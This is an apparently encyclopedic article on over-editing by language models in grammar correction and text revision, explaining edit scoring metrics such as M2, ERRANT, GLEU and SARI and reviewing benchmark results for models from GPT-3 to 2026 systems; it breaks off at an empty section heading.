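# Over-editing: unrequested changes when language models correct and rewrite text

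## What counts as an unrequested change

Over-editing means changing more of a text than a request calls for, even if the extra changes improve it. Large language models often do this when people ask them to fix grammar, polish a translation, adjust a tone or revise a document. Researchers call it overcorrection when a model doing a correction task alters text that was already acceptable. A person who asks for a grammar fix usually wants everything else to stay the same but usually doesn't say so, so deciding whether a change was unrequested requires working out what the request covered.

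Suppose a user gives a model the sentence "She go to school every days because she like it." and the request "correct the grammar". The model might return any of these:

| Output | Text | Edits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal | She goes to school every day because she likes it. | go → goes, days → day, like → likes |
| Cautious | She goes to school every day because she like it. | go → goes, days → day |
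| Over-edited | She goes to the local school every day because she likes it very much. | go → goes, days → day, like → likes, and two insertions: "the local", "very much" |

The source is the text the user provides. An edit is one replacement, insertion or deletion that turns a stretch of the source into a stretch of the output. *Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026), a survey of research on revision, adds the condition that the text be well formed before and after the edit, as when a writer inserts "in 1949" into "She died from an illness". That condition cannot apply to grammar correction, because its sources are ill formed.

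A minimal edit is the smallest change that makes a text correct, and the minimal output contains no other changes. That output is called a reference if a human corrector wrote it and researchers score systems against it. Sakaguchi, Napoles and colleagues (2016), in *Reassessing the Goals of Grammatical Error Correction*, prefer "reference" to "gold standard", which suggests that a sentence has only one right correction.

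The cautious output under-edits because it leaves out a change that the request calls for. An output can both under-edit and over-edit, for instance by leaving "she like" uncorrected and adding "local".

Protected text is the part of a source that the request does not allow the model to change. In this example, seven of the ten words are protected. The over-edited output keeps all seven in their original order, and all the damage is in what the model put between and after them, so protection has to cover those gaps as well as the words.

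A fluency edit makes correct text sound more natural. Sakaguchi and colleagues give the learner's sentence "From this scope, social media has shorten our distance." Changing "shorten" to "shortened" makes it grammatical, while a fluent version reads "From this perspective, social media has shortened the distance between us." They had people correct the same sentences under two instructions, one to make the fewest changes needed for each sentence to be grammatical and the other to make whatever changes would make it read as if a native speaker had written it. Under the fluency instruction, experts made about four edits per sentence and non-experts about seven, so even people evidently don't agree on when to stop.

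"Correct my English" can be a request for minimal corrections or for a fluent rewrite. Sakaguchi and colleagues argued that the field should aim for fluency, partly because native speakers preferred fluent rewrites to minimal corrections. Teachers have reason to disagree. CASS's *When Less is More*, a 2026 post from a corpus linguistics centre at Lancaster University, gives the example of a learner who submits "I enjoy to watch movies" to a chatbot. Learners tend to acquire a form when they consciously notice it, and a full rewrite hides the one mistake among stylistic changes, some of them above the learner's level. The standard tests for minimal correction, which use learners' writing, also favour caution. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) explains that they penalise a wrong change more heavily than a missed error. Both positions can be right because they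 concern different users. A fluency edit is over-editing when the user asked for correct grammar, but not when they asked to sound natural.

### Four kinds of unrequested change

Researchers who label revisions usually first separate edits that preserve meaning from edits that change it. *ArgRewrite V.2* (2022), a collection of student essays with their revisions, calls these surface and content revisions. The labels do not show whether an edit was requested, because the students were revising their own essays and could change any claim they liked. A slightly finer division is useful when a model edits someone else's text: harmless rewording, change of voice, change of meaning, and omission or addition.

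Harmless rewording replaces acceptable words with others that mean the same thing, as in "because she enjoys it" for "because she likes it". In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, Karpo and Chernodub (2026) list synonym swaps, stylistic polishing and rephrased clauses as the typical overcorrections of language models. Such rewording is harmless to readers of the finished text, but the user still has to check each change, and a learner may think it corrects a mistake.

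An edit can change the voice while keeping roughly the same claims. "She attends school daily, as she finds it enjoyable" no longer sounds like the writer of the source. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) includes a student essay on self-driving cars that opens with people looking for the "next thing" and later jokes about *Back to the Future*. Asked to expand the essay, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote instead that "the relentless pursuit of technological advancement drives innovation across industries" and left out the film. The request allowed the model to add material but gave it no reason to remove the joke.

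A model can change the meaning of a text even when the request is narrow. Another student in the same collection wrote that, since "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was asked to fix only the grammar. It wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and kept the conclusion that America is not ready, but dropped the "perhaps". The edit reversed the comparison, so the premise no longer supports the conclusion.

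The problem is older than chatbots. Napoles, Sakaguchi and Tetreault (2017) compared four correction systems on 100 sentences from *JFLEG*, a set of learners' sentences with fluent corrections. The system that made the most corrections changed the meaning of 15 sentences. It rewrote "First, advertissment make me to buy some thing unplanly" as "First, please let me buy something bad", which is fluent but has little to do with the source.

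Omissions remove material from the source, and additions introduce new material. "The local" is an addition because the source doesn't say where the school is. *The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) describes an omission by an AI agent that had to revise a deadline in an office document. The agent correctly wrote the new term, 30 days after acceptance, but dropped the existing requirement for a compliant invoice, which someone checking only the new date would have missed.

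These categories overlap, and the length of an edit is a poor guide to its category. Adding the word "local" also changes a claim. *ArgRewrite V.2* describes a writer who inserted "mainland", which excluded some special administrative regions from the claim. Its annotators count this as a content revision, although it looks like a surface one. The annotation guidelines in *Understanding Iterative Revision from Human-Written Text* (2022) illustrate a change of tone with "They focus" becoming "They exclusively focus". That edit arguably changes the claim too, since it rules out everything else. Counting changed words will not separate these edits from harmless ones.

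### Why correction tasks suit measurement

Corrections are a good place to look for over-editing because they leave most of a text unchanged. NUCLE is a collection of about 57,000 sentences from student essays at the National University of Singapore. Napoles and colleagues report that its annotators changed 38% of the sentences, and that the mean distance between original and correction was six characters, in sentences averaging 115 characters. When the expected change is this small, a rewritten clause is easy to notice and a program can count it. This doesn't work for summaries, which are supposed to drop most of the source's wording.

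Code allows a stricter version of the test. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) took 400 working programs, damaged each in one or two places and had models repair them. They knew in advance that undoing the damage was a minimal repair, so they could measure how far each model's repair exceeded it. In one task, the minimal repair changes a single line. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, and its version passed the same five tests as the one-line repair.

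Even here, a large change is not always unnecessary. Zhu and colleagues audited 100 working repairs that changed far more than the minimum. Of those they could classify, 82.3% contained unnecessary edits, and the rest were legitimate alternative fixes.

Prose has no comparable answer key. Sakaguchi and colleagues discuss a sentence that begins "As the development of the technology", which a corrector could equally well change to "With the development of technology" or "As technology develops". For JFLEG, four people corrected each of 1,511 sentences, with instructions to make them sound natural without unnecessary changes. Two corrections of the same sentence differed by 15 characters on average, while a correction differed from its original by only 13. At least two of the four people wrote identical corrections for only 36% of the sentences. An output that differs from one person's reference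 may therefore match what another person would have written, and every scoring formula in the field has to deal with this problem.

### The request sets the boundary

Whether a change is unrequested depends on the request, and ordinary requests are vague. A very literal model told to "fix the typos" would return the example sentence unchanged, because "go", "days" and "like" are all spelled correctly. "Improve this" would allow "She loves school and goes every day", and might even allow adding "very much". It would hardly allow adding "local", because the request gives the model no information about where the school is. A broader request permits more changes, but changes to facts are usually the last to be permitted.

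Abdulhai and colleagues defined five kinds of revision request after watching how people used a model to write essays: general improvement, minimal edits, grammar, completion of an unfinished essay, and expansion. A request for completion permits new paragraphs but, on a natural reading, no changes to the existing ones. A request for general improvement permits changes nearly everywhere, so over-editing is hard to demonstrate. Zhu and colleagues exclude such open-ended work from their study because they consider broad rewrites intentional there.

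Users can specify more precisely which changes they want. Karpo and Chernodub compare a plain instruction to fix all grammatical and spelling errors with one that demands minimal edits and bans paraphrase. Even with the ban, the model must decide what counts as an error. Another version lists 25 categories of grammatical error and forbids any edit outside them. Few people would write such an instruction for an email, so in everyday use the model has to infer which changes the user wants.

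Anthropic and OpenAI have both published how they want their models to make that inference. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Anthropic's intentions for its Claude models, says that requests should be read "neither too literally nor too liberally". One of its examples is a user who wants better flow in an essay; substantive edits to the content would be too liberal a reading. It also says that a model fixing one bug should point out other bugs it notices, but not necessarily fix them. A model editing prose could similarly point out a doubtful fact without changing it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells models to follow the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, and not to pursue goals that the instruction neither states nor logically implies. Both companies acknowledge that their models do not always behave as these documents intend.

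A request can cover edits the user doesn't mention. Wu and Wu describe a task in which a user wants one figure corrected, California's electricity total for January 2024, from 20,705,477 to 20,075,477 megawatt-hours. The model must also update a chart in a slide presentation and the conclusions that depend on the figure, while leaving the raw records and the figures for other states unchanged. A model that changed only the spreadsheet would under-edit. Similarly, if a user wants "she" changed to "they" in a sentence, the request includes changing the verbs to agree with the new subject.

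### How a language model writes a revision

By default, a language model correcting a document generates the whole text again, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, whereas a person editing it leaves the words they don't change in place. The model picks each token according to probabilities computed from the request, the source and the output so far. To return the minimal correction above, it has to generate "school", "because" and "it" again, even though they are already in the source.

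In *Copy-as-Decode*, Liu (2026) found that across one set of document edits and two sets of code repairs, between 74% and 98% of the tokens in the correct output belonged to lines that the model could have copied whole from the input. Ordinary generation doesn't prevent the model from changing those tokens, and the risk of an unwanted change grows with the length of the text. If a model reproduced each token correctly 99.9% of the time, and errors were independent (in practice they are not), a 1,000-token passage that should stay the same would come through intact only about 37% of the time. Some systems avoid this risk by generating only the edits.

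The probabilities come from training, which has several stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, after which it can continue almost any passage. Developers then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. OpenAI, for instance, fine-tunes its models on text laid out as conversations, so that they answer a request rather than continue it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, describes fine-tuning as the basis of instruction-following.

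Preference training makes a language model more likely to produce the kinds of answers that human raters prefer. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) outlines the usual procedure, in which annotators choose between two answers to the same query. Developers fit a scoring model to many such choices, then use it to adjust the language model so that preferred kinds of answers become more probable. If annotators tend to pick the smoother of two corrections, smoother corrections become more likely, even for users who wanted only a few words fixed. There is dispute over how much over-editing comes from this stage and how much from pretraining.

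## How edits are counted and scored

A language model that writes out a whole corrected sentence doesn't list its edits, so a scoring program has to identify them by comparing the output with the source. The program then compares those edits with a human corrector's. The details of this procedure determine how much an unrequested change lowers the score, and some unrequested changes don't lower it at all.

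### Hits, false edits and misses

The program splits the source and the output into tokens (here, words and punctuation marks) and aligns them by pairing each source token with an output token or with nothing. Wherever the two differ, it records an edit, which consists of a position in the source and the new text that goes there. For the over-edited version of the sentence about school, it finds the three corrections and the two insertions, five edits in all. It extracts the reference's edits in the same way, and finds three when the reference is the minimal correction.

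An edit is a hit if the reference has the same new text at the same position. Any other edit in the output is a false edit, and a reference edit that the output lacks is a miss. Edit precision is the share of the system's edits that are hits. Edit recall is the share of the reference's edits that the system made. Researchers usually combine precision (P) and recall (R) into one score:

F_β = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

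With β = 1, precision and recall count equally. With β = 0.5, precision counts for more. The outputs for the example sentence score as follows:

| Output | Hits | False edits | Misses | P | R | F0.5 | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cautious | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Over-edited | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
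| Unchanged source | 0 | 0 | 3 | undefined | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

F1 puts the cautious and over-edited outputs close together, while F0.5 separates them widely. Writing the formula in terms of edits shows why:

F0.5 = 1.25 × hits / (1.25 × hits + false edits + 0.25 × misses)

For a fixed number of correct edits, one false edit lowers F0.5 as much as four missed edits. Researchers often describe F0.5 as giving precision twice the weight of recall.

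*The CoNLL-2014 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction* (Ng, Wu and colleagues, 2014) describes a competition in which 13 teams corrected 50 essays by students in Singapore. The organizers switched from F1, used the previous year, to F0.5, arguing that users will accept a grammar checker only if its proposals are highly accurate, and that missing an error does less harm than proposing a wrong correction. In their example, a student's sentence begins "There is no a doubt, tracking system has brought many benefits", and the annotator made three edits. A system that only removes the "a" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3, so its F0.5 is 5/7, or 0.71, compared with an F1 of 0.50.

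Systems that make very few edits still score badly. The University of Franche-Comté's system, which used rules for a few kinds of error, had the highest precision in the competition, 70%. But it made under 2% of the required edits and ranked third from the bottom, with an F0.5 of 0.08.

Not all false edits are unrequested changes. If an output ended "because she liking it" where the reference has "likes", the program would record both a false edit and a miss. It would record the same for "because she enjoys it", which is correct English. Low precision can therefore come from bungled corrections as well as from changes to protected text.

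### When more than one alignment fits

The same two texts can produce different lists of edits. If a program recorded "the", "local", "very" and "much" as four separate insertions, the over-edited output would have seven edits. The text would be the same, but its precision would drop from 0.60 to 0.43 and its F0.5 from 0.65 to 0.48.

Whether a system's edit matches the annotator's also depends on how the changes are divided into edits. *Better Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* (Dahlmeier and Ng, 2012) gives the example of a system that changed "feeds word" to "feeds a word" in the sentence "Our baseline system feeds word into PB-SMT pipeline". The scoring program then in use recorded this as an insertion of "a", but the annotator had recorded it as "word" → "a word", so the program counted a correct edit as wrong.

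Their remedy, the MaxMatch (M2) scorer, considers every shortest sequence of token-level changes that turns the source into the output. It also joins neighbouring changes into longer edits if the result contains at most two unchanged words. These possibilities form a graph in which each complete path is a list of edits. Each step has a small positive weight, unless it matches a reference edit, in which case it has a negative weight too large for the positive weights to offset. The path with the lowest total weight is therefore the list with the most edits that match the reference. When Dahlmeier and Ng re-scored systems from a 2011 competition, one team's count of valid edits rose from 141 to 155.

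M2 can also undercount mistakes. *Automatic Annotation and Evaluation of Error Types for Grammatical Error Correction* (Bryant, Felice and Briscoe, 2017) gives the example of a system that changes "is a cat" to "are a cats". These are two false edits, but M2 joins them across the unchanged "a" and counts one. This is a problem for studying over-editing because a model that rewords a phrase often changes several words close together.

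Bryant and colleagues built a different program, ERRANT, which extracts a system's edits without using the reference. It considers part of speech and dictionary form when aligning tokens, which makes "guide" likely to line up with "guided", and then applies fixed rules to decide which neighbouring changes belong together. It extracts edits from the reference in the same way and compares the two lists. Its edits match those marked by human annotators with an F1 of 80% to 85% on several datasets. Because ERRANT doesn't choose the division of edits that best matches the reference, systems score lower than they do with M2. Cambridge, the top team in 2014, gets an F0.5 of 0.37 from M2 and 0.34 from ERRANT.

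ERRANT also sorts edits into 25 types, such as noun number, verb tense and spelling. Edits that fit no other type are labelled "other", including paraphrases such as "at his best" → "well". If most of a system's false edits are labelled "other", it is probably rewording text, whereas false edits to verb forms are more likely to be failed corrections.

### Excess edit distance

Another approach skips the matching and measures how far the output has moved from the source. Edit distance is the smallest number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Excess edit distance is the output's distance from the source minus the minimal correction's distance from the source. Each distance is first divided by the length of the longer of the two texts it compares.

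The example source has 11 tokens, counting the full stop, and the over-edited output has 15. Turning the source into that output takes three replacements and four insertions, so the distance is 7/15. The minimal correction takes three replacements and has 11 tokens, so its distance is 3/11. The excess is 7/15 − 3/11, about 0.19. Grouping the tokens into edits differently would not change this result, because the measure always counts "the local" as two tokens.

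The cautious output has an excess of 2/11 − 3/11, or about −0.09, and the negative sign shows under-editing. However, under-editing and over-editing can offset each other in the score. "She goes to local school every day because she like it" leaves an error and adds a word, but its excess is −0.02, close to the zero it would get if the model had done exactly what the user asked.

The measure also doesn't account for meaning. Replacing "because" with "as" is penalized as much as replacing it with "although", which reverses the sense. Replacing "like" with "enjoys" carries no extra penalty, since "like" had to change anyway. The formula also needs a known minimal correction. Zhu and colleagues had one for each of their damaged programs, but for prose a researcher has to rely on one person's reference correction.

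### GLEU and SARI

M2 and ERRANT ignore words that a system rightly left alone. Two other common metrics, GLEU and SARI, give credit for them.

GLEU adapts BLEU, a machine translation metric that measures what share of the output's short word sequences also occur in the reference. GLEU then subtracts the sequences that the output keeps from the source but the reference changes. If only pairs of neighbouring tokens are counted, 8 of the over-edited output's 14 pairs occur in the reference, so it scores 0.57. The cautious output has 8 such pairs out of 10, but GLEU subtracts the uncorrected "she like" and "like it", so it scores 0.60. The full formula uses sequences of one to four tokens and gives both outputs about 0.50, although a user who wanted only the grammar corrected would probably not consider them equally good.

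SARI, which comes from research on simplifying text, scores added, kept and deleted words separately and averages the results. On single words, the over-edited output scores 1.00 for keeping and deleting but 0.60 for adding, because only three of its seven new words are in the reference. Its average is 0.87, against 0.91 for the cautious output. On pairs of tokens, the gap is wider, at 0.69 against 0.87, because each insertion also breaks up a pair that should have stayed intact.

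When a metric gives credit for kept words, it is important to know the do-nothing baseline, which is the score for returning the source unchanged. *EDITEVAL* (Dwivedi-Yu, Schick and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models, all from 2022 or earlier, on several editing tasks. One task used sentences from Wikipedia, news and research papers that needed only light corrections. Copying the source scored a GLEU of 86.0 out of 100, higher than any of the models. On SARI, copying scored 32.3 and the best model 52.1. On JFLEG, whose references are fluent rewrites, copying scored a GLEU of only 40.5. A GLEU of 80 could therefore be excellent or worse than copying the source, depending on the texts.

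### Precision depends on the number of errors

Precision depends on how many errors a text contains as well as on how often a system over-edits, so precision figures from different kinds of text are a poor guide to which system over-edits more. For example, a system might correct every error and also make one unrequested change in every ten sentences. If the text has two errors per sentence, the system makes 20 correct edits and one false edit in ten sentences, a precision of 0.95. If the text has only one error in every ten sentences, the system makes one correct edit and one false edit, and its precision falls to 0.50 even though it over-edits at the same rate.

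Benchmarks over-represent faulty text. Only 136 of the 1,312 sentences in the CoNLL-2014 test essays needed no correction (Choshen and Abend, 2018, *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification*). In the larger NUCLE collection, annotators left 62% of sentences unchanged. A fluent writer's report would presumably contain an even larger share of clean sentences, so a system's precision on the benchmark may overstate its precision on such a report.

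Precision is uninformative for a sentence without errors, because any edit gives a precision of zero. Such sentences need a separate false-alarm rate, which is the share of error-free sentences that the system changes. If a system changes 30 of 200 correct sentences, its false-alarm rate is 15%. A swapped synonym and a complete rewrite count equally toward this rate, so it is more useful alongside a measure of how much the system changed.

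### Good edits that the reference lacks

Whether a sentence is free of errors is a matter of judgement. Ng and colleagues had two native speakers annotate the CoNLL-2014 essays independently. The first marked 2,397 errors and the second 3,331. Their agreement on which words needed correction was 0.43 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the second annotator's edits were used as the answer key, the first annotator's edits had a precision of 50% and an F0.5 of 0.45. With the roles reversed, precision was 37% and F0.5 was 0.39. These scores measure agreement with the other annotator, so they don't show that half or more of a professional corrector's edits were wrong.

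The competition also let teams propose alternative answers, which the annotators then judged, and three teams did so. The joint entry from Columbia and Illinois rose from an F0.5 of 0.37 to 0.46 and overtook Cambridge for first place.

Choshen and Abend asked crowd workers to correct 52 sentences of at most 15 words from the test essays, changing only what was necessary and not improving the style. From the variety of the replies, they estimated that a sentence has about 1,351 different corrections on average. Only one or two of these would each be chosen by at least a tenth of correctors. The 74 or so that occur at least once in a thousand tries account for three-quarters of what people write. Other workers who checked the corrections judged even the rarest valid 78% of the time. The total is an extrapolation from a small sample, but the scoring problem would remain even if it were ten times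 too high.

They then simulated a perfect corrector, which always gives a valid answer and chooses among answers as people do. Its F0.5 was 0.42 against two references. Two real systems of the time had already scored higher by making few, safe changes. Adding more references helped less and less. Even with 20, the corrector's sentence exactly matched a reference only about half the time.

A shortage of references affects what developers build as well as how systems rank. Choshen and Abend describe a system that has found a suspicious phrase and can either correct it or leave it. Leaving it earns a reward if the phrase was fine all along. Correcting it earns a reward only if the correction is valid and also appears among the references. A system trained to maximise its score will therefore leave the phrase alone whenever

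p(valid correction) × p(reference contains it) < 1 − p(phrase is wrong)

Suppose the system is 70% sure that the phrase is wrong and has a 60% chance of correcting it validly, but the references cover only 40% of valid corrections. A correction then has a 24% chance of being scored as correct, compared with 30% for leaving the phrase alone, so the system leaves it unchanged even though it is probably wrong. With complete references, a correction would have a 60% chance of being scored as correct. A score such as F0.5 discourages corrections further because it adds a penalty for false edits.

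The systems of the time behaved as this argument predicts. In one annotator's corrections, 36 sentences had six changed words, while no system produced more than five such sentences. Systems fell furthest short of human correctors on word choice, where there are many valid answers, and came closest on matters such as articles and plurals. Choshen and Abend acknowledge that this pattern could have other causes, since word choice is also harder. For a more direct test, they took 100 candidate corrections of each sentence from one system and picked the one with the best score. As they added references, the chosen corrections changed more words.

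All this applies to systems that developers tuned to the benchmark, and to a general-purpose chatbot only if its developers train it on the same scores. Any chatbot's score can still be too low, because a valid edit counts as false if no annotator thought of it.

### References made from the system's own output

In *How Good (really) are Grammatical Error Correction Systems?*, Rozovskaya and Roth (2021) asked an annotator to correct a system's output rather than the source text, changing as little as possible while preserving the source's meaning. The resulting reference is close to what the system wrote, so an acceptable edit no longer counts as false merely because someone else would have chosen a different one.

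They did this for 100 sentences from each of four collections of learners' writing, two English and two Russian. Correction systems usually rank several candidate outputs, and the experiment covered lower-ranked candidates as well as first choices. On the English benchmark BEA, the precision of the first choice rose from 65.9% with the ordinary reference to 88.4% with the new one, and that of the tenth choice rose from 34.8% to 75.0%. In both cases, roughly two-thirds of the edits counted as wrong with the ordinary reference were acceptable.

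The tenth-choice candidates also contained more edits, with 220 against 125 in the first choices and 202 in the ordinary reference. The systems could evidently produce more extensive corrections of decent quality but ranked them low. Rozovskaya and Roth suggest that the low ranking comes from training on single references, which fits Choshen and Abend's argument.

The new references, however, understate over-editing, because an annotator who starts from the system's output has no reason to undo harmless rewording. One learner wrote that "the actors had a great performance", and the ordinary reference changes "had" to "gave". The system's tenth choice was "the actors performed very well", and the annotator saw nothing wrong with it and left it unchanged. Its precision is therefore perfect, even though the system replaced the whole phrase when changing one word would have been enough. Ordinary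 references overstate over-editing, so the share of unnecessary edits in the tenth choices on BEA plausibly lies between 25% and 65%, and some of the 25% will be failed attempts at real errors.

### Agreement with human judges

Researchers usually test a metric by checking whether it ranks systems as people do. Kobayashi, Mita and Komachi (2024), in *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction*, created SEEDA, a collection of human ratings, for this purpose. Three native speakers of English judged 12 systems' corrections of the CoNLL-2014 essays, along with two human corrections and the unchanged source. They ranked whole sentences in context and, separately, decided whether each individual edit improved the text and corrected an error.

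Judging individual edits and judging whole sentences can produce very different results. A student discussing hereditary disease wrote a garbled question about whether sufferers keep it "a secret of infrom their relatives". One system changed this to whether a sufferer should "keep it a secret or inform their relatives", and another to whether a sufferer does "keep it a secret from their relatives". Both versions ranked first when judged edit by edit, but the second ranked last when judged as a sentence. Each of its edits is defensible, but together they remove the choice the student was asking about, between keeping the disease secret and telling the family.

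Both methods ranked a human fluency rewrite first, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (now an old model) second, and the unchanged source last. The human minimal correction was in the upper middle. M2 had scored the human corrections and GPT-3.5 below other systems. In ratings of older systems from 2015, by contrast, the unchanged source had ranked tenth of 13, ahead of three systems that evidently made the text worse.

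Kobayashi and colleagues found that most metrics agreed less with human judges on newer systems than on older ones, and concluded that traditional metrics are poor at scoring fluent outputs with many edits. M2 and ERRANT, which score edits, agreed more with human ratings when those ratings also concerned edits, so part of the earlier disagreement came from comparing edit scores with ratings of something else.

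However, these ratings are a doubtful guide to over-editing. The judges had to say which text was better or whether an edit improved it, without being told that a user wanted only the grammar fixed. A metric can therefore agree with them more closely by becoming more tolerant of fluent rewriting. The metrics don't take the user's request into account either, except through the choice of reference. The same fluency edit may count as correct when the references are fluent rewrites, but it is a false positive when they are minimal corrections.

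SEEDA has nevertheless become the usual test for new metrics. *JELV* (2025) calls it more reliable than the 2015 ratings, which later work had found problematic. *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluator for Grammatical Error Correction* (2024) used it to test language models as judges of corrections. SEEDA ranks systems by using a rating algorithm to convert many pairwise human comparisons into one score per system, whereas metrics have tended to use other methods, such as averaging sentence scores. *Rethinking Evaluation Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) found that metrics agree better with the human judges when they use SEEDA's ranking procedure.

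Recent work such as *JELV* tries to solve the shortage of references. *JELV* proposes an automatic judge of whether each edit is valid, which can also add new references to a collection. Many good edits would then no longer be counted as false positives. But the judge doesn't check whether the user asked for the edit, so replacing "likes" with "enjoys" would pass.

In *Grammatical Error Correction Evaluation by Optimally Transporting Edit Representation*, Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) replace exact matching with partial matching. Their metric, UOT-ERRANT, starts from ERRANT's edits. For each edit, it uses a neural network to convert the corrected sentence, with and without that edit, into two vectors (lists of numbers that represent the sentence's content), then subtracts one from the other. The resulting vector represents how the edit changes the sentence, and its length measures the size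 of the change. The metric then pairs the output's edits with the reference's edits so that the paired vectors are as similar overall as possible.

The method can leave edits wholly or partly unmatched. The matched amount replaces hits in the formulas for precision, recall and F0.5, which otherwise stay the same. The unmatched amount in the output measures overcorrection, and the unmatched amount in the reference measures undercorrection. In the example sentence, "very much" has no counterpart in the reference and would mostly stay unmatched. If an output had "enjoys" where the reference has "likes", the two edits would probably mostly match, instead of counting as one false edit and one miss.

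On SEEDA, UOT-ERRANT agreed with the human judges more than ERRANT did, especially when the comparison included fluent rewrites with many edits. It also weights edits by their effect, and Goto and colleagues found that edits to content words, such as nouns and verbs, tend to have longer vectors. Inserting "local" should therefore carry more weight than inserting a comma, while ERRANT doesn't distinguish between them in this way. However, the weights come from a general-purpose language network, and a short word such as "not" can change a claim more than a long phrase.

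## Overcorrection when language models fix grammar

Tests of grammar correction since 2023 have fairly consistently found that general-purpose language models score well when the references are fluent rewrites but lose precision when the references are minimal corrections.

### Early tests

Fang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT a Highly Fluent Grammatical Error Correction System?*, tested ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time. Their prompt asked it to correct any grammatical errors "while keeping the original sentence structure unchanged as much as possible". They compared it with GECToR, a much smaller system trained on learners' sentences and their corrections to label each word with an edit. Omelianchuk, Liubonko and colleagues (2024), in *Pillars of Grammatical Error Correction*, ran a similar comparison with GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2. They told GPT-4 to fix all mistakes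 and return the original text if there were none.

Both studies used BEA-2019, a benchmark of essays, mostly by learners, corrected with as few changes as possible. They used different parts of it, so their scores can be compared only within each study.

| Study | System | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | False edits per 100 reference edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fang and colleagues | ChatGPT | 30.5% | 69.0% | 0.34 | 157 |
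| Fang and colleagues | GECToR | 76.7% | 57.8% | 0.72 | 18 |
| Omelianchuk and colleagues | GPT-4 | 42.5% | 45.0% | 0.43 | 61 |
| Omelianchuk and colleagues | Llama 2 (7B) | 19.1% | 34.1% | 0.21 | 144 |
| Omelianchuk and colleagues | Llama 2 (7B), fine-tuned | 58.3% | 46.0% | 0.55 | 33 |
| Omelianchuk and colleagues | GECToR, retrained | 64.6% | 37.2% | 0.56 | 20 |

The last column is calculated from precision and recall. For every 100 edits in the reference, ChatGPT made 69 and added 157 others, while GECToR made 58 and added 18 others. ChatGPT fixed more of the errors, but over two-thirds of its edits had no match in the reference. Fine-tuning the small Llama model on human corrections cut its false edits from 144 to 33 and increased its correct ones, so a language model can evidently edit sparingly, even if a plain request doesn't make it do so.

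On JFLEG, however, where the references are fluent rewrites, ChatGPT's best GLEU was 63.5 out of 100, compared with 58.6 for GECToR. In *Analyzing the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in Grammatical Error Correction*, Coyne, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2023) got 65.0 from GPT-4, the highest JFLEG score published at that time. With the same prompt, GPT-4 had an F0.5 of only 0.53 on BEA-2019, compared with 0.73 for a dedicated system. They had chosen the prompt by its JFLEG score, which probably encouraged fluent rewriting.

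Stricter prompts didn't solve the problem. In *Prompting open-source and commercial language models for grammatical error correction*, Davis, Caines and colleagues (2024) tried ten models with instructions such as "Change as few words as possible". On essays by intermediate learners, GPT-4 with its best prompt had a precision of 47% and a recall of 48%. Some models corrected too little. Google's FLAN-T5, one of the smaller models, had a precision of 62% but a recall of only 21%. On a further set of these essays, it was the best of the nine models tried, but its F0.5 was 0.46, compared with 0.63 for a dedicated system.

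In *Exploring Effectiveness of GPT-3 in Grammatical Error Correction*, Loem, Kaneko and colleagues (2023) compared asking GPT-3 to revise a sentence "with proper grammar" and asking it to improve the sentence's fluency. GPT-3 changed more text when asked for fluency, so it did respond to the wording. But when the prompt contained no examples, the outputs for the two requests scored about the same on JFLEG. This suggests the model was already rewriting for fluency when asked only to fix grammar.

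### Newer models

Models from 2026 still overcorrect. Karpo and Chernodub tested several on BEA-2019, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which now have successors. When simply asked to fix the errors, the models had high recall, but their precision was often below 45%, close to the older GPT-4's 42.5% on the same essays.

Asking for minimal edits raised F0.5 by 0.01 to 0.11 for every model except Claude Opus 4.6, whose score hardly changed. It also lowered recall by 6 to 22 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved the highest F0.5, 0.59, when the prompt also included worked examples and a list of permitted error types. The retrained GECToR, which has only about 300 million parameters, scored 0.56.

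Fine-tuning works better than a plain prompt. In *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (Labib, Wang and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o, by then an old model, scored 0.46 on these essays with a plain prompt and 0.66 after training on corrections of learners' writing. The training methods in *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* have a similar aim. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) instead has a model correct the text several times and keeps only the edits that enough of the attempts share.

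The low precision of current models seems to come from the extra changes they make rather than from weak grammar. *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind* (2026) describes a test of 15 sentences containing 39 points of grammar. GPT-5 handled all 39, and Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and even GPT-4o handled 38. The misses were defensible alternatives, such as "The researcher" where the answer key had "A researcher". The test is very small, but its results fit the models' high recall on BEA-2019.

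These scores probably understate the problem for people who write well, because precision falls when a text has fewer errors, and about 64% of the sentences in the BEA-2019 development essays need a correction. Davis and colleagues noticed that their models did better on writing by beginners and intermediate learners than on writing by advanced learners and native speakers, as we would expect if models keep making false edits when there is little to correct.

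### Kinds of false edit

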